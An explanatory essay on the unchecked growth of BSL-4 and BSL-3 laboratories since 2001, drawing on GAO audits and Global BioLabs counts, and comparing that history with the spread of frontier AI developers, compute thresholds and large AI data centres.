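# The global spread of BSL-4 laboratories as a comparison for the spread of frontier AI

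## Maximum-containment laboratories and the official warnings about their growth

Scientists work with the deadliest known pathogens in BSL-4 laboratories. These laboratories have multiplied since 2001, but no single body is responsible for their total number or combined risk. The purpose of the comparison with artificial intelligence (AI) is to judge whether that history is a useful guide to a world in which more and more organisations can build the most capable AI systems.

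A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A compute site is a data centre with enough specialised chips to train or run such models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can copy them as a file. The laboratory terms need more explanation, partly because almost every figure about laboratories depends on what its compilers chose to count.

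### What a biosafety level is

The US Department of Health and Human Services sorts work with pathogens into four biosafety levels (BSLs) in a manual that laboratory staff treat as their code of practice. The table condenses the summary of these levels in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

| Level | Typical agents | Main precautions |
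|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | A bench and a sink |
| 2 | Agents of human disease that enter through cuts, the mouth or mucous membranes | Limited access, gloves and coats, ventilated cabinets for work that splashes or makes aerosols |
| 3 | Agents that may spread through the air, such as Q fever or highly pathogenic avian influenza | Controlled access, double self-closing doors, inward airflow, no recirculated exhaust air |
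| 4 | Exotic agents with a high risk of life-threatening disease, such as Ebola, Marburg and smallpox | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, in a separate building or isolated zone |

At level 4, the worker either handles everything inside a sealed cabinet or wears a full-body suit fed with air at higher pressure than the room, so that air flows out through any tear. The laboratory has its own air supply, exhaust, vacuum and decontamination systems. Staff change clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, and decontaminate all material before it leaves. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called high-containment laboratories, and those at level 4 are also called maximum-containment laboratories.

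A biosafety level describes the containment that a piece of work calls for, not a licence or a type of building. The manual recommends level 2 for diagnostic work on the anthrax bacterium and level 3 for experiments that spray it into the air, so a room's level can change from one day to the next depending on the work done there.

Federal law regulates the possession of dangerous pathogens, not the ownership of a BSL-4 laboratory. Since 2002, anyone in the United States who possesses, uses or transfers a "select agent" (a pathogen or toxin on an official list of severe threats) has had to register with either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, accept inspections, and have the FBI screen staff who get access. CDC officials told GAO that they believed they knew of every working BSL-4 laboratory, since nobody would pay for such a building without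 meaning to use select agents in it. That assumption is reasonable, but GAO found a possible exception in Richmond, Virginia, where a state laboratory would not have to register if its staff commissioned it with harmless simulants and did their diagnostic work without live agents.

### Building after the anthrax letters

For decades, only two organisations in the United States had BSL-4 laboratories: the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the CDC in Atlanta. Three more joined them in the 1990s. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to two senators and several journalists. Twenty-two people contracted the disease and five died, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes, 2007), testimony by GAO's chief technologist to a House subcommittee. The federal institute for infectious diseases complained of a shortage of high-containment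 space for developing vaccines and treatments, and Congress paid for more. Spending on new biodefence research came to about $1 billion a year.

Each agency assessed its own needs and obtained its own funding over several budget cycles. GAO considered this understandable in an emergency. It was more critical when it found, more than seven years later, that nobody had yet projected how many laboratories the country needed, where, or for what purpose.

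Rhodes counted 15 BSL-4 laboratories in 2007, up from five before the attacks, but that total included at least one still in planning. GAO's 2009 report listed seven in operation and expected 13 once the projects then under way opened. The two totals use different counting methods, so they do not show a decline.

The number of registered BSL-3 laboratories grew far more, from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, with universities adding the most. Over the same years, the CDC office that inspects them went from 25 inspectors to 28, while its budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million. The number of BSL-3 laboratories per inspector therefore rose from roughly 17 to 49. Nobody had evaluated how this affected the quality of inspections.

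These figures cover only laboratories that register because they hold select agents. Registrants could also count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. Officials and experts told GAO that usable floor area would be a better measure, but that data on it were often unavailable.

### What the auditors found

GAO's 2007 testimony already contained the finding it has repeated ever since. All 12 federal agencies that GAO asked said they were not responsible for tracking all the country's high-containment laboratories. None knew how many there were, though several said they needed to know. Intelligence officials later explained that a determined scientist could take a small amount of a select agent to an unregistered laboratory and grow more there, so after another anthrax attack investigators would want a list of the unregistered laboratories as well as the registered ones.

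This was the basis for the 2009 report's argument about aggregate risk, the combined risk from all laboratories. Most experts told GAO that every high-containment laboratory carries some baseline risk, so more laboratories mean more total risk. But no agency was responsible for finding out whether total risk rises in proportion to the number of laboratories, or faster, or slower. The registration rules required each laboratory to assess only its own risks. As a result, no federal agency could tell whether the country had too few laboratories, too many, or more than it could run safely.

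In 2007, GAO's Rhodes told Congress that the risks would be greater at new laboratories with less experience. GAO was more cautious on this point in 2009, when it wrote that nobody knew how new and established laboratories compared.

The 2009 report also examined four incidents, chosen because they showed different kinds of failure and left a good paper trail.

In the first, the anthrax letters, the FBI alleged in 2008 that the sole culprit was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army institute for 28 years. Ivins died that July, so no court ever tested the allegation. GAO examined how spores could have been taken from a flask under his control, which had originally held a litre of liquid with some 30 billion spores in each millilitre. Someone could have removed some of the liquid and topped the flask up with water, and the ordinary error in counting spores could have hidden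 a loss of up to 5 per cent, or about 1.5 trillion spores. A thief could also have taken an amount too small to detect and grown more from it. GAO concluded that no available technology could give complete control over an inventory of things that reproduce. It also noted that, if Ivins was guilty, he was the only rogue insider in about 60 years among several thousand people with the opportunity.

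In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while cleaning a chamber used to spray *Brucella* bacteria. The researcher was an experienced microbiologist but had no training in that organism and no approval to work with it. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later and noticed nothing, because nobody yet knew about the infection, which took more than two months to diagnose. The university then failed to report the case for a year, until an outside watchdog group found it in documents obtained for another purpose. The university paid a $1 million fine.

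The third case occurred in June 2007, when lightning struck near the CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta. Both mains and backup power failed for about an hour, which stopped the fans that keep air flowing inwards. Builders on a neighbouring site had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and nobody had noticed. The laboratory had not yet opened and held no pathogens.

The fourth happened in Britain, where foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near the Pirbright laboratories in August 2007. Investigators suspected that live virus had leaked from cracked drains into the soil and left the site in mud on vehicles. A disagreement over who was responsible for maintaining a pipe may have contributed.

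No human pathogen escaped from a working BSL-4 laboratory in any of these cases, and GAO itself judged the overall safety record of high-containment laboratories to be good. The incidents show how containment can fail, through problems with drains, cables, training and reporting, but they are weaker evidence of how often it fails.

Perimeter security also varied among BSL-4 laboratories. In a separate assessment, GAO found that three of the five then operating had all or nearly all of 15 key controls, while the other two lacked controls such as cameras on every outside entrance.

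### What became of the recommendation

In 2009, GAO chiefly recommended that the National Security Advisor name a single entity to evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government. This entity would determine how many laboratories the country had, how many it needed and where, what aggregate risk they carried, and what oversight they required. It would also develop national standards for designing, building and running them.

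The White House did not comment at the time. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reports that the national security staff later said spending resources on such an entity would not serve the country's security. When the auditors asked what criteria the decision was based on, the staff referred them to the White House science office. GAO lists the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented".

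The science office went further, denying both that high-containment laboratories had expanded and that expansion had raised overall risk. GAO answered the first point with the number of registered laboratories, which had risen again to 1,495 in 2010, though it admitted that this count was incomplete. It answered the second with probability theory. If laboratory *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of an accident in a given year, and the laboratories operate independently, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Every extra laboratory with a *p* above zero raises that chance, however good its filters are. GAO did not say how large the increase was.

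The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a new laboratory doesn't change the risk elsewhere. If a new laboratory takes over work from a less safe one, the total risk could fall. To find out whether it rises or falls, someone would need to be responsible for measuring it, and the White House had declined to create that role.

GAO then made two smaller requests of the science office: to assess biodefence research needs periodically, including whether suitable laboratories existed, and to examine whether national standards were necessary. GAO closed both requests as implemented. It closed the second because the office reported that it had been examining the question, which did not require any standards to be adopted.

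Later audits examined how agencies ran their existing laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reviewed eight departments and 15 of their agencies, found that senior officials at five of the departments did not routinely see inspection results, and made 33 recommendations. A second GAO report with the same main title, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), examined cases in which staff wrongly thought they had made a pathogen harmless. The total number of such cases between 2003 and 2015 was unknown.

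In *High-Containment Laboratories*, another testimony to Congress, Denigan-Macauley (2017) described new lapses. A military laboratory had unknowingly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, and vials of smallpox had been forgotten in a government storeroom. No infections followed, according to agency documents. The larger concern was the independence of oversight, since the CDC and the Department of Agriculture both regulate select agents and own laboratories that use them. Experts also doubted the value of having inspectors count vials, because a thief could take a sample and replicate it unnoticed.

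GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) put the number of laboratories in the select agent programme at 276. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 1,495 because it counts registered organisations, each of which may have many laboratories. The agencies carried out all 11 of the report's recommendations. On the whole, they have been willing to improve the oversight of laboratories they already regulate, but a separate request about how many laboratories there should be failed.

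### The same argument in Istanbul

The question of need also came up internationally. The National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012) summarises a workshop that the US National Research Council held in Istanbul in July 2011, with 68 participants from 32 countries and funding from the US State Department. The summary is individually authored and reports the speakers' opinions, not a consensus finding of the Council.

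Jennifer Gaudioso of Sandia National Laboratories said laboratories can be built for reasons that have little to do with disease, such as national prestige, a university's hope of outside funding, or distrust between countries. That distrust had grown during the 2009 influenza pandemic, when rich countries were slow to share the vaccine they had promised. Another participant added that private firms may build BSL-3 laboratories to win government contracts, even if the laboratories lose money. Sandia had looked at the cost of a BSL-3 laboratory, decided against building one, and found partners instead. Its sister institution at Los Alamos built one that was still not functional seven years later.

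Others argued the opposite. They said that in an outbreak people will do diagnostic work in whatever rooms they have, and that planners should weigh that danger against the danger of adding another site that holds pathogens. GAO's formula leaves out this consideration. Many added that moving samples across borders is so difficult that a country wanting access to a laboratory more or less has to build one. One participant held that a country's right to protect its own citizens came before any regional plan.

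Both GAO and the National Academies workshop participants worried about upkeep. One speaker at the workshop questioned whether poorer countries would keep copying Western designs that use a lot of energy, and the National Academies summary notes that donors do not always check how a new laboratory fits with existing ones. GAO had found the same weakness in the United States, where one source typically pays for construction and another for maintenance, and where university laboratories depend on research grants that may end. The workshop's estimate was that about two dozen BSL-4 laboratories were operating worldwide, but later counts are higher.

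### American oversight since 2025

Recent American policy has restricted dangerous experiments but placed few limits on the laboratories themselves. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful, for instance by helping them spread. The order also ended funding for risky work in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. According to PolicyRisk, grant holders could become ineligible for five years under the order.

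The permanent rules followed in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026), from the federal health department's preparedness office, replaces a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research. Agencies may no longer fund work that produces any of seven outcomes, among them greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) points out that the test is now the likely consequence of the research rather than whether the pathogen is on a short list. The rules were due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

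Scientists have objected to the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research from more than one side. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter control, fears their vague wording could prove either too lax or too strict. The article also describes an independent board that will review proposals in place of the funding agencies. The board answers part of GAO's complaint about independence, but it will judge projects one at a time.

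A national biosafety agency would be a bigger change. GAO never drafted a plan for one, though its comparisons nearly outline one. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that work with pathogens but owns none of them, and new high-containment laboratories need its consent or a licence before they start work. The United States did something similar for nuclear power in 1974, when Congress took regulation away from the commission that also promoted the industry. A narrower bill before Congress in 2026, the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026*, would require distributors of highly pathogenic agents to keep logbooks.

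Some of what GAO asked for in 2009 now exists, including a clearer definition of exposure to a select agent, but three of the larger gaps remain. No office is responsible for determining how many high-containment laboratories the country needs or their combined risk, and neither the 2025 order nor the 2026 policy creates one. Laboratories without select agents still have no general duty to register, so the number of BSL-3 laboratories is still unknown. Outside the select agent rules, safe practice depends largely on guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties beyond those rules, and notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

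## What the worldwide counts of these laboratories found

No international body keeps a full register of high-containment laboratories. For BSL-4 laboratories, the closest thing to one is Global BioLabs, which Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University launched in May 2021. People were then arguing over whether COVID-19 had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Lentzos and Koblentz set out to show how many other BSL-4 laboratories existed, where they were and what rules applied to them.

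### How the list came together

Lentzos, Koblentz and their students started with laboratories named in earlier studies and reports. They read each institution's website for details such as construction dates and research focus, then searched the scientific literature and the internet to fill the gaps. They then contacted the laboratories to check the entries, and an international group of experts reviewed the result. Because countries define maximum containment differently, the team applied the criteria in the World Health Organization (WHO) laboratory manual throughout.

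The map is based on public information, as Koblentz said when George Mason University (2021) announced it. Nearly every BSL-4 laboratory has a website, which reduces the risk of omissions, though the map would miss a secret laboratory. Laboratories that governments have announced are a greater source of uncertainty, because governments may never build them.

Lentzos and Koblentz (2021), in *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens*, counted 59 laboratories operating, under construction or planned, in 23 countries. By the start of 2023 the total was 69 in 27 countries, with 51 operating, three under construction and 15 planned, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*.

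| Region | All, 2021 | All, 2023 | Operating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| Asia | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| North America | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Oceania | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| South America | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Asia accounts for seven of the ten extra laboratories, and most of those in its pipeline were still only planned. India, which had two, had announced four more. The number of working laboratories worldwide had probably about doubled, from the two dozen or so that the Istanbul workshop estimated in 2011 to 51, though the two figures come from different compilers. The Japan Times (2023) compared the total of 69 with a figure of 25 from about a decade earlier, which suggests nearly threefold growth, but the 69 includes 18 laboratories that had not opened.

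The typical BSL-4 laboratory is a small civilian one in a city. Of the 62 that King's College London could locate, 46 have, or will have, more than 50,000 people living within 2.5 miles. Government public health bodies own 41 of the 66 with a known owner, while 13 are mainly for defence, ten are at universities and two are privately owned. Of the 46 with floor area data, 22 are smaller than 200 square metres, about the size of a singles tennis court, and nine are larger than 1,000 square metres. Wuhan's has 3,000 square metres. This variation supports the view of GAO's experts, who preferred measuring floor area to simply counting laboratories.

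A count of BSL-4 laboratories also leaves out some of the most worrying experiments. Scientists have reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and tried to make other pathogens more transmissible or more virulent, in BSL-3+ laboratories, which are level 3 laboratories with extra precautions. No international guidance defines these precautions, so King's College London could count only the laboratories that call themselves BSL-3+. It found 57, of which 55 were operating and 40 were in Europe or North America. There is little or no research showing that the extra precautions make the riskier work safe enough.

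### Scoring the host countries

In 2023 the King's College London team also scored the laws of all 27 countries, including those whose laboratories did not exist yet. It used 41 metrics worth 48 points: 20 for biosafety (preventing accidents), 18 for biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse) and 10 for oversight of dual-use research (peaceful research whose results could be used to cause harm). Most metrics are worth one point, which a country earns by having a national legal requirement, such as one for staff training or incident reporting; official guidance earns nothing. A few points reward other things, such as having a professional biosafety association or belonging to international groups. A national law on dual-use research is worth four points, the most of any item, so a country without one can score at most six out of ten in that category.

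Twenty-one of the 27 countries scored high on biosafety, 12 on biosecurity, and only one, Canada, on dual-use research. A high score in practice meant about 70 per cent of the points or more.

| Country | BSL-4 laboratories, 2023 | Biosafety (20) | Biosecurity (18) | Dual-use (10) | Total (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Operating, one more planned | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 |
| United States | Operating, two more on the way | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 |
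| China | Operating, one more planned | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| Germany | Operating | 19 | 9 | 4 | 32 |
| Brazil | First one planned | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| India | Two operating, four more planned | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | First one under construction | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Gabon | One operating | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Canada lost only two points, because it had no rule requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and no national programme to make scientists aware of dual-use risks. Côte d'Ivoire earned no points for national laws. Its five points came from having a biosafety association, taking part in international groups and treaties, and some self-governance by its scientists. Brazil was also preparing for its first BSL-4 laboratory and scored 18 out of 20 on biosafety, so not all newcomers are badly prepared. The team pointed out that a country that has not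 yet built its laboratory still has time to pass the missing laws.

These scores are a weaker guide to safety than the rankings suggest, as King's College London made clear. They show whether a law exists, not how rigorously a government enforces it or how well laboratories comply. They also leave out stricter rules set by a regional government or by a laboratory itself. China's one-point lead over Germany therefore reflects only their written national laws. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) accepted the same limit when it compared the United States with other large economies, reviewing each country's documents without evaluating enforcement.

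To get some sense of enforcement, the Global BioLabs team ranked the 27 countries on quality of government and stability, using indexes from the World Bank, Transparency International and others. Twelve of the 51 operating laboratories were in countries in the bottom half for quality of government, compared with ten of the 18 unbuilt ones. The share is much higher among the unbuilt laboratories, though India accounts for four of the ten. The ranking also correlated with the scorecard (0.61, where 1 is a perfect match), so weak laws and weak government tend to occur together.

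In 2021 Lentzos and Koblentz wrote that only about a quarter of the countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored high on biosafety and biosecurity. They used the Global Health Security Index that year but switched to their own measure for 2023, so the 2023 results are not evidence of improvement since 2021.

### Why a later count reached 110

In 2025, Muluneh and colleagues at the University of New South Wales published a much higher total in the *Journal of Public Health*. They counted 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, compare these figures with Global BioLabs' count of 69 and a WHO figure of 43, and treat the differences as a disagreement between sources.

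Growth is a poor explanation for the difference between the counts of 69 and 110. The Global BioLabs total rose by ten in a little under two years, and it already included every laboratory the team knew to be planned, so another 41 by 2025 would have required a sudden rush of new projects. The geography is even harder to explain by growth. Garbuglia and colleagues place 46 per cent of the 110, or about 51 laboratories, in WHO's European region. Global BioLabs had 27 there, including Kazakhstan, which WHO counts as European, and only three of those were unbuilt. More than half of the gap therefore comes from a region where hardly any new laboratories were known to be planned or under construction.

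Most of the difference must therefore come from what each team counted, but Garbuglia and colleagues repeat the totals without the counting rules, so it is unclear exactly where the counts diverge. Some of the same researchers mapped animal laboratories in *Mapping Veterinary Microbiology Laboratories in the World for Enhanced Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Sims, Goshu Muluneh and colleagues, 2025). They searched for terms such as "ABSL-4", the animal equivalent of BSL-4, and took coordinates from Google Maps. If they found the BSL-4 laboratories in a similar way, they may have included sites that Global BioLabs would have removed after contacting them, but this is a guess. The counts also differ on individual countries. Garbuglia and colleagues list a BSL-4 laboratory in Kyrgyzstan, which is not among Global BioLabs' 27 countries.

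Counts of American laboratories had differed in the same way. Garbuglia and colleagues collected figures for 2007 and 2008, including totals of 11 and 12. Excluding laboratories that were under construction or unconfirmed reduces both totals to seven.

The BSL-3 figures are even less certain. For *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched English-language papers from 2006 to 2021 for institutions that mentioned BSL-3 work. They found these laboratories in 57 countries, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a review of Brazil's facilities. Muluneh and colleagues found them in 149 countries. The Georgetown count would miss any diagnostic laboratory that never publishes.

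### What international bodies can require

Very little of the international system is binding. WHO issues manuals and guidance to its 194 member states but cannot enforce them. Every two years it inspects the two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, that hold the last stocks of smallpox virus. King's College London suggested that WHO might one day oversee other high-risk laboratories in a similar way. For now, WHO's reviews of countries' preparedness for health emergencies are voluntary, and laboratory safety and security is one of the 19 subjects they cover. Decroly, Berche and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* that the loss of American funding for WHO will make it harder for poorer countries to carry out good laboratory policies.

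The 185 members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, are supposed to exchange annual declarations that include their BSL-4 laboratories. Between 78 and 92 members did so each year from 2017 to 2021, and 35 to 40 per cent of those made their declarations public. No state has to declare a BSL-3+ laboratory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring biological agents, but it does not deal with accidents.

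There is also a technical standard, ISO 35001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2019. It describes a management system that covers who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks and report incidents, and how managers correct mistakes. An outside auditor can check a laboratory against it. Adoption is voluntary and has been slow. No BSL-4 laboratory had signed up by June 2021, and nearly five years later Decroly and colleagues wrote that relatively few institutions had put the standard into practice and that it offers little help in quantifying risk. Garbuglia and colleagues note that some European countries have no accredited body able to carry out the audit.

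Even universal adoption would leave large differences between countries. WHO places the virus that causes Crimean–Congo haemorrhagic fever in its highest risk group. Britain, France and Germany recommend BSL-4 conditions for diagnosing it, the United States and South Africa allow BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2. The level a government chooses for such a virus partly determines whether it thinks it needs a BSL-4 laboratory.

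National regulators also share good practice through an International Experts Group, which had 11 member countries in 2023. King's College London observed that the groups most concerned with laboratory safety have few members and little authority, while WHO and the other large organisations have the standing but give the subject low priority. None of these bodies has a role in deciding how many laboratories a country builds.

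Proposals to change this differ in ambition. Garbuglia and colleagues want an independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could examine buildings, research and maintenance budgets. The Global BioLabs team liked the idea of a single powerful body but thought that creating one would take years and might fail. In the meantime, they preferred to have the regulators' group audit laboratories against ISO 35001. Decroly and colleagues suggest that funders could refuse grants, and journals could reject papers, unless the scientists documented how they had managed the risks. This would not need a treaty, but it would miss any laboratory that doesn't seek grants or publish its work.

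### The case for building more

Most people who worry about these laboratories agree that the world needs some of them. Decroly and colleagues, who want stricter safety rules, consider research on pathogens that could cause pandemics absolutely necessary for developing medical countermeasures. There is also a good argument that the world needs more of these laboratories in certain places. Africa has had repeated outbreaks of Ebola, but in 2023 it had two operating BSL-4 laboratories, compared with 24 in Europe. China helped Sierra Leone build its first permanent BSL-3 laboratory in 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic.

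Morse (2025), in *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, attributes the continued growth in high-containment laboratories to a series of outbreaks, from SARS to COVID-19 and mpox. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that several governments in Southeast Asia have said they want BSL-4 laboratories to fight infectious disease, but it doubts that their oversight is sufficient.

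Supporters can point to a good safety record at BSL-4 laboratories. Decroly and colleagues call accidents "vanishingly rare" in well-managed ones. That qualification matters, because the SARS virus escaped from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan in 2003, which they blame on poor oversight. Garbuglia and colleagues summarise a survey of incidents from 2000 to 2021 that found 309 infections and escapes, eight of them fatal, and traced 69 per cent to mistakes in procedure. Pathogens from the highest risk group accounted for fewer than 7 per cent of the escapes. This is weaker evidence for the safety of BSL-4 laboratories than it looks, because on Muluneh's figures there are about 30 BSL-3 laboratories for every BSL-4 one, and because many incidents go unreported.

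If accidents usually come from failures of procedure, then trained staff and steady funding matter more than the building, and new laboratories often lack both. The Science for Africa Foundation argues for more pathogen laboratories in Africa but acknowledges shortages of staff, spare parts and regular audits. Of 11 African countries that WHO surveyed in 2016, only one had national rules for designing and building a BSL-3 laboratory.

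Indian ministries each built BSL-3 laboratories for their own purposes, and *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity* (2026) links this rapid expansion and its uneven staffing to growing safety and security concerns. The government has responded by joining 22 of the existing laboratories into a national network to make better use of them. Two leading institutes have trained staff from these laboratories to test samples from people, livestock, wildlife and the environment.

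## The case for comparing them with frontier AI developers

People who write about AI have borrowed from laboratory safety for years, but they have mostly taken the graded safety levels or the registration rules, which have little to do with how many laboratories there are. The comparison here is about having many separate sites, each with its own safety arrangements, and nobody answerable for the total.

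### Borrowed levels and borrowed rules

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined a series of "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic modelled these on the biosafety levels, as tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic's RSP* (2025) notes. Each level set out the safeguards that Anthropic thought a given degree of capability would need. The company also promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

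Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and stopped specifying safeguards more than one level ahead. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised a public risk report every three to six months. Its main reason was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that paused to finish its safeguards would fall behind those that continued.

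Graded levels don't help with that problem. They set out how a single laboratory or company should handle its pathogens or models, so the total risk could still be higher than anyone would have chosen, even if everyone followed them. GAO made much the same complaint about rules under which each laboratory assessed only its own risks.

Others have drawn on the American rules on select agents. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) cites them as a precedent for requiring approval while a dangerous technology is still being developed, because holders must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) looks to the same programme for lessons, partly because some AI risks may arise during training, before release. But the select agent programme supervises each holder separately, so copying it would still leave nobody in charge of the total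 number of holders.

### Who argues from the total

No source discussed here makes the whole argument, so it has to be put together from parts. The claim about aggregate risk comes from GAO, which was writing about laboratories. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, comes closer, but it is still about biological accidents. It warns that AI is increasing the number of people attempting advanced biological work, including in under-resourced laboratories, and that this may raise the aggregate risk of accidents.

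An article in Lawfare argues that once one developer builds an AI system, a handful of others can often match it within months, and that society is relying on purely voluntary safety practices as more groups catch up. This argument does not depend on laboratories. The Japan Times (2022) reported that some virologists saw the spread of BSL-4 laboratories as "the germ equivalent of the nuclear proliferation", but it did not mention a link to AI.

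The comparison depends on the claim that the laboratories' history is evidence about what will happen as AI developers multiply. The record suggests this but doesn't prove it. American officials declined to make anyone responsible for the number and combined risk of high-containment laboratories, even though auditors repeatedly asked them to and hardly anyone doubted that the pathogens were dangerous. It would be a little surprising if governments found this easier with AI, where people still disagree about how dangerous the technology is and companies do most of the development.

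*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear energy instead, because frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, and governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. If that is right, the premise of the laboratory comparison is doubtful, since frontier developers would not spread widely.

### How many developers and models

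Regulators usually sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose "systemic risks", and the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶.

The first model that outside researchers put above 10²⁶ operations of training compute was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection is very uncertain, with roughly 10 models for 2027 in the cautious scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but a regulator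 might count them as two. Counts of American laboratories had the same problem, because some registered a room and others a whole suite.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a broader count of models by country. It uses Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which includes highly cited and historically significant ones as well as the most capable. Of the 95 from 2025, the United States produced 50, China 30, South Korea five, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The total of 95 was slightly lower than in 2024, and Stanford HAI found the frontier increasingly concentrated in a few organisations.

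Whether frontier AI is "spreading" depends on whether the frontier is defined by a fixed amount of compute or by the current leaders. The number of models above any fixed amount of compute rises quickly, because hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. The group of leading developers has not grown in the same way. The spread of BSL-4 laboratories is easier to track because the standard they must meet does not change every year. If the worry is that many organisations will soon have what only the leaders have today, the fixed threshold is the better measure, and on that measure the comparison with laboratories holds.

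The case for that measure weakened in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these included some that had advanced the frontier, and outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for SB 53, but since June it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which would bring more of its own models under regulation.

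The disclosure alarmed some people who want international limits on AI. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more. Both points can be true, and a count of models above 10²⁶ would include some of the most capable ones but miss others, much as a count of BSL-4 laboratories misses the worrying influenza experiments done at BSL-3+.

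Another possible yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that developers use it to set common limits, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures. But only the developer can measure loss, and it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems.

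### Mapping the compute sites

Data centres are easier to find than models. Epoch AI maps large AI data centres from satellite images and building permits, and in November 2026 it covered 96. Together, their computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 with cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The table lists four of the largest, with computing capacity given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

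| Site | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

This effort closely resembles Global BioLabs. In both cases, a small research group with no official mandate used public information to compile a list that no government or international body had published in full. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* confirms that no comprehensive public database of data centre locations exists. It also reports mismatches between company announcements and satellite images, which is a good argument for having outsiders check.

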